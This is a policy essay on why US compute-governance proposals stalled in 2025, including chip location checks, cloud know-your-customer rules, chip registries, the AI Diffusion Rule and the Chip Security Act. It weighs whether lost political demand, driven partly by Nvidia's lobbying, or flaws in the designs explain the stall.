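# Why compute governance stalled in 2025: lost political demand or flaws in the design

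## What was proposed, and what became of it

Compute governance means steering AI development by controlling, monitoring or recording access to the computing hardware it needs. Between 2023 and early 2025, researchers and then US officials proposed several ways of doing this: built-in chip functions that would report or limit how the chips are used, identity checks on people who rent chips through the cloud, and records of who holds which chip. By the end of 2025, most of these efforts had stalled. President Trump had revoked one set of requirements, the Commerce Department was declining to enforce a finished rule, and the more ambitious ideas had never become draft regulations. The two competing explanations are a loss of political demand and flaws in the proposals.

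### Why chips looked governable

A company that wants to build a leading AI model needs data, algorithms, skilled people and a lot of compute. Data, algorithms and finished models are harder to control than chips because anyone can copy them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) made what has become the standard case for starting with the hardware, based on four properties of compute.

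Large-scale training is detectable because it takes thousands of specialised chips working together in a data centre, which uses so much electricity that it is hard to hide. Chips are also excludable because they are physical objects, so a seller or a government can prevent someone from getting them. Finally, compute is quantifiable, and US export rules already depend on this. They rank chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) includes a TechCrunch estimate that 12 million TPP is equivalent to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or roughly 16,000 TPP each.

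The chip supply chain is also very narrow. A handful of firms dominate chip design, fabrication and extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest circuits. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge institute with authors on the paper, noted in its summary that some steps in the chain have only one to three companies, while each dual-use product on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's lists has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. It also reported that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of high-end chips in 2022, and about one in 400,000 of all chips, so a regime aimed at them could leave games consoles and small academic clusters alone. Much of this literature draws comparisons with nuclear technology. Uranium enrichment, like AI training, puts a scarce input through a long and expensive process that inspectors have some hope of monitoring.

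Sastry and colleagues acknowledged limits to compute governance. As algorithms improve, a given capability needs fewer chips, and some dangerous models are small. Controls give buyers a reason to smuggle chips or build their own supply chain, and monitoring can expose trade secrets and private data. The paper lists a dozen illustrative mechanisms, and its nineteen authors disagreed about which, if any, would be desirable. They also warned that some ideas were already being piloted while others still needed fundamental research.

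By then the US government was using the same properties in a blunter way. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, and it tightened the restrictions a year later. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) pointed out that nobody can take back an exported chip or control what its owner does with it, and that a Chinese company that could not buy the chips could still rent time on them through the cloud. A third problem was diversion, the movement of legally exported chips to a buyer or country not allowed to have them.

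### Three families of proposal

A hardware mechanism is a function in or attached to an AI chip that reports the chip's location or use, or limits that use. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) set out the first full design for one. Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, wanted governments to be able to confirm that nobody had used large numbers of chips for a training run that broke agreed rules. This is called training-run verification, which means checking a developer's claims about how much computing power a model's training used, and for what. In his scheme, a chip's firmware would occasionally save a snapshot of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The developer would keep a transcript of the run's data, settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would sample some chips and test whether the transcript could have produced the snapshots.

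Shavit called his work a high-level design, said it was not "shovel-ready", and set out what was missing. The known methods for checking transcripts were open to forgery. Firmware had no straightforward way to tell AI training from, say, climate modelling. Buyers already had hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the necessary security features. He also wrote that researchers should have the technical means ready in case the political will for rules on AI training ever appeared, so at the time of the founding paper neither the political demand nor a working design existed yet.

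The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, brought the idea closer to what US agencies were already doing. *Secure, Governable Chips* (January 2024) focused on export controls and treated international agreements as a later use. It mainly proposed operating licences, under which a chip would stop working unless it held a valid key that the manufacturer or a regulator renewed periodically. Chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia already had many of the necessary features, but the manufacturers had designed them for commercial settings, where well-funded attackers with physical access to the chip are not the usual concern. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to harden these features. It asked the White House for an executive order setting up a working group under the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and suggested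 that Commerce encourage chip firms to do the research by making promises about future access to export markets.

Cloud verification requires no change to the chips, but firms that rent them out must establish who their customers are and, in stronger versions, what they run. Egan and Heim published the first full scheme in October 2023, when US cloud providers had no obligation to verify a customer's identity before selling access to advanced AI compute. They borrowed the know-your-customer (KYC) check from banking, where an institution establishes a customer's identity and ultimate owner before serving them. The checks would apply above a threshold of total operations, which providers can work out from the chip-hours they already bill. Above that threshold, providers would also keep records and report customers who matched a government list of high-risk profiles. Egan and Heim opposed a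 blanket ban on Chinese customers because they thought it would reduce American firms' market share and push China towards its own suppliers. They also saw an advantage in renting out compute over exporting chips, because a provider can see how much compute a customer is using and can switch it off.

A chip registry, the simplest of these ideas, is a record of each advanced chip's identity, owner and declared location, updated at every transfer. Shavit's scheme needed one, which he called a chip-owner directory, so that inspectors could draw a fair sample and know that nobody was hiding a stockpile. Fewer than two dozen plants in the world could make the chips, so he thought it feasible to count them at the source and then tie each chip's ID to its owner through a chain of custody. Sastry and colleagues proposed an international version in February 2024, which drew press coverage such as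 The Next Web's *AI chip tags can fight espionage from hostile states, report says* (2024). Some later versions add a location check, which tests whether a chip is where its owner declared it to be, usually by timing its replies to trusted servers.

Hardware mechanisms also depend on the registry. CNAS noted in its January 2024 report that on-chip controls would need a way to track who owned the chips, plus inspections where tampering was a concern. The tracking was still missing at the end of that year. According to CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), neither exporters nor Commerce officials could reliably tell where exported chips ended up.

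### How far each proposal got

Outside export controls, the main American attempt to give compute governance legal force was Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. It required AI developers to report any training run above a set number of operations, with a separate threshold for models trained on biological sequence data. US cloud firms were to report foreign customers' runs above the general threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari 2026), an engineer's survey of the field, lists two further duties: verifying the identity of foreign cloud customers, and reporting computing clusters with a capacity above 10²⁰ operations per second and networking above 100 gigabits per second. A president can revoke a predecessor's executive order, and Trump revoked this one in January 2025.

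Two draft regulations would have given these duties a firmer legal basis. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud firms to identify their foreign customers. In September 2024 BIS proposed requiring developers of the largest models and owners of the largest clusters to report to it regularly. Commerce does not appear to have finalized either rule, and whether it has formally withdrawn them is unconfirmed.

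Ansari takes the executive order as showing that governments can administer compute reporting and that cloud firms can do their part, although nobody tested how accurate the reports would be if firms tried to cheat. The claim about cloud firms seems generous, because their duties needed regulations to take effect, and those regulations seem to have got no further than a proposal.

The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS issued in the last days of the Biden administration, went furthest on paper. It took effect on 13 January 2025, but firms generally had until 15 May to comply, and some security obligations for data centres would have begun only in January 2026, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells in *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*. The rule would have rationed advanced chips worldwide by requiring exporters to have a licence to send them to any country.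 How easily exporters could get a licence, or whether an exception applied, depended on which of three tiers the country was in. Mondaq's *Reversal Of Certain Artificial Intelligence Export Control Rules* describes the restrictions as little for the closest allies, moderate for a middle group and significant for the rest.

Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* gives a longer list of the provisions tied to those tiers. The rule placed eighteen countries in the top tier and gave other countries allocations, in effect quotas of computing power. Data-centre operators could apply for one of two forms of approved status, both with access and security conditions. The "universal" form limited where an operator could place its computing power, and the "national" form set a ceiling for each country. The rule created new exceptions, including one for low processing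 performance. It also brought the weights of advanced models under export control for the first time and extended American jurisdiction over covered chips, including ones made abroad, to every destination.

The rule controlled who could have the chips and how many, but it was not quite a hardware mechanism, a KYC scheme or a registry. Quotas for each country make sense only if someone can find out where the chips are, and CNAS had said a month earlier that officials did not know this.

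On 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance date, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule. ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* reported that week that Commerce called the requirements burdensome and that chipmakers and foreign governments had complained loudly. At that point BIS had only told its enforcement officials to ignore the rule until it could formally revoke it, and the text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months. In the meantime, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), companies could not be sure which parts still applied, because some of them restated older BIS guidance.

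A new rule on remote access to chips formally ended the earlier rule on 19 November 2026. It removed the worldwide licence requirement, the control on model weights and the approval scheme for data centres, as the law firm Holland & Knight explained in *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Morrison Foerster reported that it kept two provisions, an exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of American jurisdiction over advanced chips. According to the new rule, its predecessor "has never been enforced".

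Customer checks have since returned through other rules. In January, a BIS rule in the Federal Register (2026) made them a condition of some chip exports to China, and the November rule requires certain overseas data centres to identify their end users. Chip tracking is still only proposed in Senate bills, as Tang (2026) reported in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*.

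| Proposal | Who proposed it | Furthest legal step | End of 2025 | 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-run verification, March 2023 | Shavit | None | No draft rule | No draft rule known |
| Reporting duties of Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | President Biden | In force from October 2023 | Revoked in January 2025 | Still revoked |
| On-chip controls and operating licences, January 2024 | CNAS | A Commerce request for comment on the idea, October 2023 | No draft rule | No draft rule known |
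| KYC checks by cloud firms, January 2024 | Commerce Department; Egan and Heim had published a scheme in October 2023 | Proposed rule | No final rule known | Formal status unconfirmed; narrower checks now attach to some chip exports |
| International chip registry, February 2024 | Sastry and colleagues; Shavit had sketched a directory in March 2023 | None | No draft rule | No registry; Senate bills would have Commerce track AI chips |
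| Regular reporting by developers and cluster owners, September 2024 | BIS | Proposed rule | No final rule known | Formal status unconfirmed |
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | BIS | Interim final rule, in effect from 13 January 2025 | In the regulations, unenforced | Mostly rescinded on 19 November 2026 |

Europe is a partial exception. The EU's AI Act places extra obligations on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and Ansari, writing in April 2026, treats that threshold as current law. The threshold relies on compute figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical check, so it is much less demanding than most of the proposals in the table.

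### Two readings of the same record

"Stalled" describes these seven proposals only loosely, because they ended at different stages. Shavit's verification scheme, the operating licence and the registry never became draft rules, so a new administration had nothing to cancel. The two Commerce proposals got as far as published drafts. Officials stopped the completed AI Diffusion Rule just before compliance was due to begin. The duties in the executive order had legal force until a president removed them. An explanation of why officials halted a finished rule may not explain why nobody drafted rules for the first three.

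One reading is that these measures were sound but lost political demand (the willingness of those in power to adopt and enforce a measure at its known cost) when Washington shifted its focus to competitiveness in 2025. The other is that they had design flaws, meaning costs or technical gaps that would remain even with strong political support, and that the shift only exposed them. The readings differ on whether the measures would have been adopted if support had held.

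If the Biden administration's policy had continued, the executive order and the AI Diffusion Rule would fairly clearly have gone ahead, since both were already adopted. The order's reporting duties would have stayed in force, and companies would have had to start complying with the diffusion rule on 15 May 2025. It is much less certain whether the rule would have worked, or kept its support once its quotas began to restrict exports.

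It is harder to tell why the Commerce drafts stalled. BIS proposed the reporting rule only four months before Biden left office, so the lack of a final version is weak evidence either way. The cloud proposal had a full year under the administration that wrote it, which slightly weakens the case that the change of president caused its failure. But a year is not long for a regulation that would affect a whole industry and its foreign customers.

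The hardware proposals could not have been widely deployed by the end of 2025, even with strong political support. Counting from January 2024, CNAS's estimate puts hardened chips somewhere between the middle of 2025 and the start of 2028, and Ansari cites a further four years before enough of them would be in use. Their absence at the end of 2025 is therefore little evidence of either lost political demand or a flawed design. Political support could, however, have produced an order to start building them. CNAS asked for a first step in that direction when Biden had a year left in office and had signed the executive order barely two months earlier, but no such order came.

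## The case that political demand was lost

Most people who blame politics for the stall base their case on location checks. Supporters of these checks think that many chips already in data centres could run them after a software update, whereas hardened chips could hardly have been ready by the end of 2025.

They include the sponsors of the Chip Security Act, a bill to make exporters of advanced AI chips verify where those chips are. Tom Cotton, the Arkansas Republican who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, introduced it in May 2025. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced a House version on 15 May with Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former physicist and chip designer. The House bill had eight sponsors from both parties, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). Outside Congress, the advocacy arm of the Center for AI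 Safety, a research non-profit, has made the same case, and so has Autumn Dorsey, a former policy analyst at the conservative Heritage Foundation. In *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, Dorsey (2026) noted that Nvidia already offers its customers an optional location service, but wrote that "a mandatory, standardized requirement to use it" is missing.

### A cheap check for a known problem

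The argument that political demand was lost starts with the cost of verifying where chips are. Most people use estimates from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, which Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* set out in 2025. Nvidia would need a firmware update, which might cost less than $1 million, and someone would have to run 100 to 500 trusted servers near the world's main data centres. Each server would cost about $25,000 a year, for a total of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. IAPS thought the work could take as little as six months. James Petrie, a compute security expert at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, told Transformer that Nvidia's processors already contained the encryption key such a check needed.

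Foster had said much the same before his bill appeared. In Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*, he called the technology readily available and largely built in to Nvidia's chips, and the independent experts Reuters interviewed agreed. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, in *The Chip Security Act*, quoted Nvidia's statement that software for location checks was "technically feasible to develop". The Fund reads too much into that statement, since software can be feasible to develop and still not work well at scale, but the statement is hard to reconcile with a claim that nobody could do it.

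The need for tracking was the easier part to show. *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act*, from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 advanced AI chips, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, into China in 2024. It also puts Huawei's output at 200,000 AI chips a year. If both figures are roughly right, smugglers supplied China with about 70% as many chips as its leading manufacturer could make. Any estimate of a black market is uncertain, but Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary who oversees export controls for Trump as head of BIS, called the smuggling "just a fact" and worried that what his agents caught was "just the tip of the iceberg".

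In further cases, the Justice Department indicted three Chinese nationals in November 2025 and charged three more people in March 2026 over chips worth billions of dollars, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Nvidia has also changed its position. In 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence that any AI chips had been diverted. By October 2026 the company was telling MIT Technology Review that the known diversion was insignificant compared with the computing capacity China already had, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026).

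The check looked cheap, and the government admitted the problem. Supporters of the check blame the people who could have ordered it but preferred to sell more chips. Chris Miller, the author of *Chip War*, told Transformer that White House policy had shifted "toward prioritising US chip firms' market share".

### What changed in Washington

Trump's first moves on AI concerned developers. He revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025 and on 23 January signed Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". Six months later his officials published an AI Action Plan under the new order. Its three signatories, including the science adviser Michael Kratsios and the AI adviser David Sacks, described the president's vision as "global AI dominance", according to the copy Ernest Chiang posted online. *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025), by the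 law firm Skadden, summarised the approach as deregulation, faster permits, procurement and export control.

Policy on chip exports changed less directly, and at first it became stricter. In mid-April 2025 the administration began requiring a licence for sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for China to stay within earlier American limits. The Decoder's *Nvidia posts record sales, but China sanctions take a multibillion-dollar toll* reported that Nvidia gave up $2.5 billion of planned shipments that quarter and wrote off $4.5 billion. The administration therefore cannot have cared only about Nvidia's market share.

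Next, on 13 May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said that the requirements would have stifled American innovation and that the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by putting them in a second tier. BIS promised a replacement, and on the same day it published guidance on how companies could keep diverted chips out of their supply chains. Reuters reported that Trump was touring the Middle East that week and announcing deals to send AI chips there, over the objections of some people in his own government.

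The clearest turn came in the summer. According to Observer's *Nvidia Tops Wall Street Estimates* (2025), Huang persuaded Trump to let H20 sales to China resume, and Nvidia agreed to hand over 15% of the revenue. Nvidia's finance chief said that by late August the US government had still not published a regulation to put the arrangement into effect. Trump's officials described the change as part of a trade deal for rare-earth magnets. China reduced the effect of the change by turning against the chip on security grounds, and Nvidia reportedly stopped making it. The administration still went on to allow case-by-case sales of the H200, a better chip than any China could make.

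A turn toward competitiveness in Washington describes the events of January 2025 better than those of July. Trump dropped domestic oversight of AI developers on principle, within days of taking office. By contrast, he tightened restrictions on chip sales to China before loosening them in July, after a personal appeal from the head of the company with most to gain. In that case, one firm seems to have won an argument inside the White House.

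### The GAIN AI Act

Something similar happened in the autumn over the GAIN AI Act, a measure by Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican. It would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China and other countries under an American arms embargo. This was the year's main fight over AI chips in Congress, and it showed which side had more influence there. But the measure was not compute governance in the sense of the seven proposals, since nobody would have tracked chips or checked what customers were running on them.

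Supporters put the GAIN AI Act into the Senate's version of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. Sacks urged Senate Republicans to take it out. The administration feared that it would undercut the plan to flood world markets with American chips and conflict with recent deals on sales to China, according to the law firm Akin Gump's note *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025). The Senate kept it anyway and approved the bill "easily" on the night of 9 October, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Passes AI Chip Export Limits on Nvidia, AMD to China* (2025).

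The House version of the bill had no such provision, as Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* noted, so negotiators from the two chambers had to decide whether to keep the measure. On 20 November, Bloomberg Government's *White House Asks Congress to Reject Bill Curbing Nvidia Exports* (2025) reported that White House officials were asking members to reject it. Huang came to Washington on 3 December and spoke to the press outside the Speaker's office. By then the negotiators had left the measure out, according to Transport Topics' *Nvidia's Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight*. Microsoft and Amazon, two of Nvidia's biggest customers, had backed it.

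Supporters and opponents of the GAIN AI Act disagreed about whether it was needed. *Senate Passes GAIN AI Act in the NDAA*, a statement from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigned for the bill, said that buyers in late 2024 faced a wait of about a year for Nvidia's Blackwell chips. *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, answered that there was no shortage, citing Nvidia's assurance that it never deprived American customers and Kratsios's remark in July that there were more than enough chips. A legislator could have voted against the bill on those grounds without being lobbied.

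Still, Nvidia's lobbying had grown sharply. CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* used federal filings to trace the company's spending from $90,000 in 2022 to nearly $5 million in 2025, and its lobbyists from four to 34. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, puts the 2025 figure at $6 million, up from $640,000 in 2024, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Neither outlet explains why the figures differ, but both report a steep rise. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the chipmakers' trade body, spent a record $1.8 million on lobbying in 2025, and a former official there told CBS that Nvidia had come to dominate it.

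A year later Banks told Huang directly that Nvidia had spent $5 million to fight the GAIN AI Act. That is close to the company's lobbying budget for 2025, so he was probably counting all of that year's lobbying as opposition to his bill. The sum is tiny for a company that took in $46.7 billion in a single quarter. It is also about what IAPS estimated a worldwide network of location servers would cost to run for a year.

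### The Action Plan's recommendation

The White House's AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 recommended exploring location verification for chips, which counts against the claim that Washington lost interest. The plan told the Commerce Department, Kratsios's Office of Science and Technology Policy and the National Security Council to "explore" with chip companies how location checks, whether already built into AI chips or still to be developed, could keep the chips out of countries of concern. Export Compliance Daily's *White House Calls for New Chip Equipment Controls, 'Creative' Enforcement* (2025) reported the wording, along with a recommendation for more monitoring in countries where the risk of diversion was high.

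An administration that thought tracking worthless, or hostile to its aims, would have left this recommendation out. Its inclusion is also weak evidence against the view that the flaws in location checks were obvious by then. But "explore" commits the government to very little. The sentence set no deadline and required no agency to write a rule, so it doesn't show that the White House was willing to accept the downsides of adopting the measure.

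Officials' later actions fit that description. On 5 August Kratsios told Bloomberg Television that there was "discussion" of software or physical changes to chips that would make them easier to track, but that he had not personally talked to Nvidia or AMD about it, as Lee, Amin and Lun reported in *U.S. explores location trackers for AI chips, official says*. Others in his office may have done so, but no tracking requirement followed that year. Kratsios was in South Korea that day to address a meeting of Asia-Pacific ministers, and his speech, which the White House published as *Remarks by Director Kratsios at the APEC Digital and AI Ministerial Meeting* (2025), carried the heading "Accelerating American AI Exports".

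The plan was also narrower than its supporters sometimes suggest. The White House had shown some interest in only part of one of the three families of proposal. Interconnect's *Five Interesting Things about the White House AI Action Plan* pointed out that the plan contained no restrictions on cloud services. Verifying the location of every chip in a legal cluster in Malaysia would not reveal who was renting it.

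### Whether tracking helps exports

Supporters of tracking had a second reason to think the turn to competitiveness should not have hurt them, because they believed tracking would let America export more. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that if BIS cannot tell where chips go, it has two bad options. It can refuse sales to any country with a smuggling problem, which pushes those countries towards Chinese suppliers, or it can approve the sales and accept that some chips will end up in China. A reliable location check would let BIS approve sales to honest buyers in risky countries.

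In 2025 Huizenga offered the Chip Security Act as an amendment to the House defence bill. His *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* opens by declaring that American technology should be the foundation of the world's AI. CNAS (2025) called its own version of the idea a "protect and promote" strategy. This framing suited a Republican White House, but it also had a practical basis, because officials who knew where each chip was would have had less reason to impose quotas like those in the AI Diffusion Rule.

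The industry did not accept the argument. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association and TechNet, another trade group, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that tracking could "come at too great a cost and without achieving its stated goals". The more serious worry is that foreign customers would stop trusting American chips. In *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the think tank CSIS repeated the IAPS cost estimates and added the expense of audits and compliance staff, but thought that chipmakers feared this loss of trust more. It compared the chips with the F-35 fighter, which Spain, Portugal and Switzerland had been reconsidering partly because of American control over its software. Within weeks of the H20's reprieve, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over supposed backdoors in the chip, although the bill's supporters say that a location check needs no backdoor.

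Nobody has good evidence on how many customers would leave. For now they have few alternatives, since even the Fund's critics do not claim that Huawei can supply the world. People who argue about exports also have different markets in mind. Tracking might make it easier to sell chips to Malaysia or the Gulf, but it does not help a company sell to China itself, a market that Huang valued at $50 billion. Nvidia needed looser controls for that, and chips that China can buy legally do not need to be smuggled or tracked.

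In 2025, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, another Washington think tank, told Transformer that location checks only make sense while the American government "cares about restricting China's chip access", and that this might not last. Demand for tracking depends on demand for the export controls it would enforce. Supporters' argument that tracking helps competitiveness may well be right about allies, but it could still have failed to persuade a White House that was thinking about sales to China. Washington never gave up the controls altogether, though. Nvidia's Blackwell chips stayed off limits to China, so there was still a reason to look for smuggled chips.

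### Absent or blocked

"Lost demand" can mean that few people with power still wanted these measures, or that many of them did but a small group with a lot at stake stopped them. The difference matters because a blocked majority can act as soon as the obstacle weakens, whereas demand that had disappeared would have to be rebuilt.

Demand for chip tracking in Congress was not falling in 2025. Cotton and Huizenga introduced their bills in the same month that BIS abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule. The Senate then passed the GAIN AI Act against the wishes of a Republican White House. In January 2026, weeks after that measure was defeated, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–2 for the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would give Congress a chance to block some chip exports to China (Kasanmascheff, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). Two months later the same committee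 passed the Chip Security Act. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House's China committee, argued that it was in line with Trump's own Action Plan.

Former congressional staff have also described how the blocking worked. They told Semafor that Nvidia had assured them in 2025 that nobody could build what the Chip Security Act required without entirely new technology, and that smugglers would easily fool it. One of them said a committee spent six months undoing what Nvidia had told other offices, as relayed from Semafor's report in Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026). But Foster says that when he discussed the technical details with Nvidia's representatives, they told him that of course they could do it. Both accounts became public in November 2026, when attacking Nvidia had become easy. Foster admits that the company never put its answer in writing, and Nvidia has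 not confirmed it.

According to the same Semafor report, Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, joined a call in January 2026 with more than a dozen officials who were working out the terms for H200 sales to China. He told them that Trump wanted the matter to "go fast", and he called a requirement to identify cloud customers a deal-killer. A former Commerce official told CBS that the department had come to care more about Nvidia's success than about national security. BIS says that agencies routinely discuss licence conditions with companies. Nvidia's pressure did not eliminate customer checks, which the rule BIS published that January made a condition of some exports.

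Nvidia's lobbying succeeded in 2025 because the White House agreed with it. Microsoft and Amazon also have money and political connections, and they lost. If the president had wanted location checks, he could have told Commerce to begin writing a rule in July, when his own staff had just recommended exploring them. Demand therefore persisted in Congress but was weak in the executive branch, and Nvidia's influence helps to explain why it stayed weak there.

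Events in November 2026 provided a rough test of this argument. Huang stepped down for eleven days over his relationship with a woman who had led Megaspeed, a Singapore customer that American prosecutors were investigating for smuggling (Megaspeed denies wrongdoing). Bloomberg's Maggie Eastland reported that by 3 December congressional leaders and the last committee chairman whose consent they needed had agreed to put the Chip Security Act into the defence bill. Neither chamber had voted on the final package by 4 December. By 11 November the administration had worked with Congress on the export bills but had still not endorsed them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

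The bill moved quickly once Nvidia was in trouble, as one would expect if a majority already wanted to pass it. But this evidence is imperfect, because the Democrats had just won control of the next Congress, and Foster says the scandal won over some of his colleagues, so some of the demand was new. The votes of October 2025 and early 2026 are better evidence because they came before the election and the scandal.

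All of this evidence concerns keeping chips away from China. None of these sponsors tried to restore the reporting duties of Executive Order 14110 or to have inspectors verify training runs, and demand for those measures does seem to have been "absent". Even Foster scaled back his plans. Before the House bill appeared, he told Reuters he also wanted rules to stop unlicensed chips from starting up, which is close to the operating licence CNAS had proposed. The bill he co-led required location checks and left any stronger features to a later study. He now says he will propose licences next year for running advanced chips.

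## The case that the designs were flawed

People who blame the designs can accept that Nvidia lobbied hard. They think the lobbying worked because the objections were good, and that a government eager to adopt these measures would have run into the same problems a little later. Most of them are chipmakers or trade groups with money at stake. But the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, which has long opposed backdoors in encryption, makes much the same case. Ansari, who wants hardware governance to succeed and calls for more research on it, makes part of it too.

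Critics of the designs often combine three separate complaints: that the mechanisms did not work yet, that they would make chips less secure, and that they would drive customers away from American firms. Each could be true without the others. A location check could work perfectly and still put off foreign buyers, and an operating licence that nobody has built can't yet make a chip less secure.

### Whether the mechanisms worked

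In a July 2025 letter to the House Foreign Affairs Committee about the Chip Security Act, the trade associations said that nobody had tested the technology at global scale, for reliability, or against people trying to cheat it. The bill also seemed to depend on every chip being able to answer a remote server, but many data centres are "air-gapped", meaning cut off from the internet. The associations wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology to review the technology and set standards before Congress required anything. In March 2026, the chipmakers' trade body, SIA (2026), still objected to "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms".

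The Center for AI Safety Action Fund called this a catch-22, because the industry opposed deploying the checks and then cited the lack of deployment as evidence against them. The criticism is fair about testing at global scale, but less fair about testing whether the checks could be cheated, since a few thousand chips and a team of paid attackers would have made a useful trial. The associations, whose members make the chips, did not offer to run one.

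The bill's sponsors made some concessions. The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) required only techniques that were "feasible and appropriate" at the time of enactment, but it allowed 180 days for the work, the most optimistic estimate anyone had offered. By late August, Huizenga was circulating a House text that allowed a year and permitted on-site audits instead of remote checks, which would accommodate air-gapped data centres.

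Ansari criticizes the field as a whole. After reviewing proposals published between 2022 and 2026, Ansari concluded that policy researchers, lawyers and political scientists had written almost all of them. Ansari says they invoked on-chip meters and kill switches without asking whether anyone could build them, what they would cost, when they would be ready, and which attackers they would have to withstand. The tools that already work are mostly administrative, such as billing records, electricity readings and inspections, while the ones an international treaty would most need are still at the research stage.

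This criticism is too hard on the founding papers. Shavit listed the missing pieces of his own scheme, and CNAS published a development timeline that Ansari relies on. Sastry and colleagues called remote enforcement through hardware "highly speculative". The criticism fits some later treaty proposals better, such as the "Global Compute Pause Button" that Ansari describes, which needs chips to enforce limits on their own use.

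Unready technology also explains only part of what happened in 2025. It explains well why nobody drafted rules for operating licences or training-run verification. But the executive order, the two Commerce proposals and the AI Diffusion Rule relied on paperwork and needed no new technology, so unreadiness doesn't explain whatever was wrong with them.

### A remote switch in every chip

The best-known statement of the security objection is *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which Nvidia published in early August 2025. David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer and a former US government cybersecurity official, wrote in it that there was "no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor" and that a kill switch would be a gift to hackers. He compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake of a car he had sold.

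The technical reasoning behind this is sound. A chip that accepts outside orders needs a way to distinguish real orders from fake ones. Normally the authority signs each order with a secret key, and the chip checks the signature with a matching public key built in at the factory. Anyone who steals the secret key, or finds a mistake in the code that checks signatures, can issue orders that the chip will accept. Because every chip of that model has the same design, one theft or one mistake could expose all of them at once, which security engineers call a single point of failure.

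An operating licence can also fail when nobody attacks it. In one design Ansari describes, thousands of small blocks on the chip count down an allowance, and the chip stops working properly when the allowance runs out. If the licensing authority's servers went down for long enough, honest customers would lose the use of their machines.

Chip designers have a mixed record with features like these. Intel built a protected area called SGX into its processors to keep secrets safe even from the machine's owner, and researchers broke it repeatedly. A software patch may not fix a weakness in the silicon, and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy pointed out that older chips would keep their flaws for as long as anyone used them.

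However, AI chips already have remote functions. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund noted that they can prove their configuration to a distant server, and that Nvidia sells this as a feature. They also accept signed firmware, so anyone who stole Nvidia's signing key could already do a lot of damage. The extra risk so depends on what the new function can do. Attackers who broke a location check might learn where sensitive chips are, or use a bug in the new code to gain further access. The Center worries about revealing locations because military and intelligence sites use the same chip models. Attackers who broke an operating licence could shut down data centres around the world.

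Reber's argument is much stronger against operating licences than against location checks. He also overstated how much was at risk. His list of uses of Nvidia's processors included CT scanners, air-traffic radar and casino machines, but these proposals targeted data-centre chips, and Huizenga's August text was explicitly limited to them.

Reber did make an exception for software, writing that "optional software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors". The Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes this line against Nvidia but leaves out the word "optional". The omission matters because the bill would make the feature compulsory. Smugglers would presumably opt out of any feature that users controlled.

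### The Clipper chip

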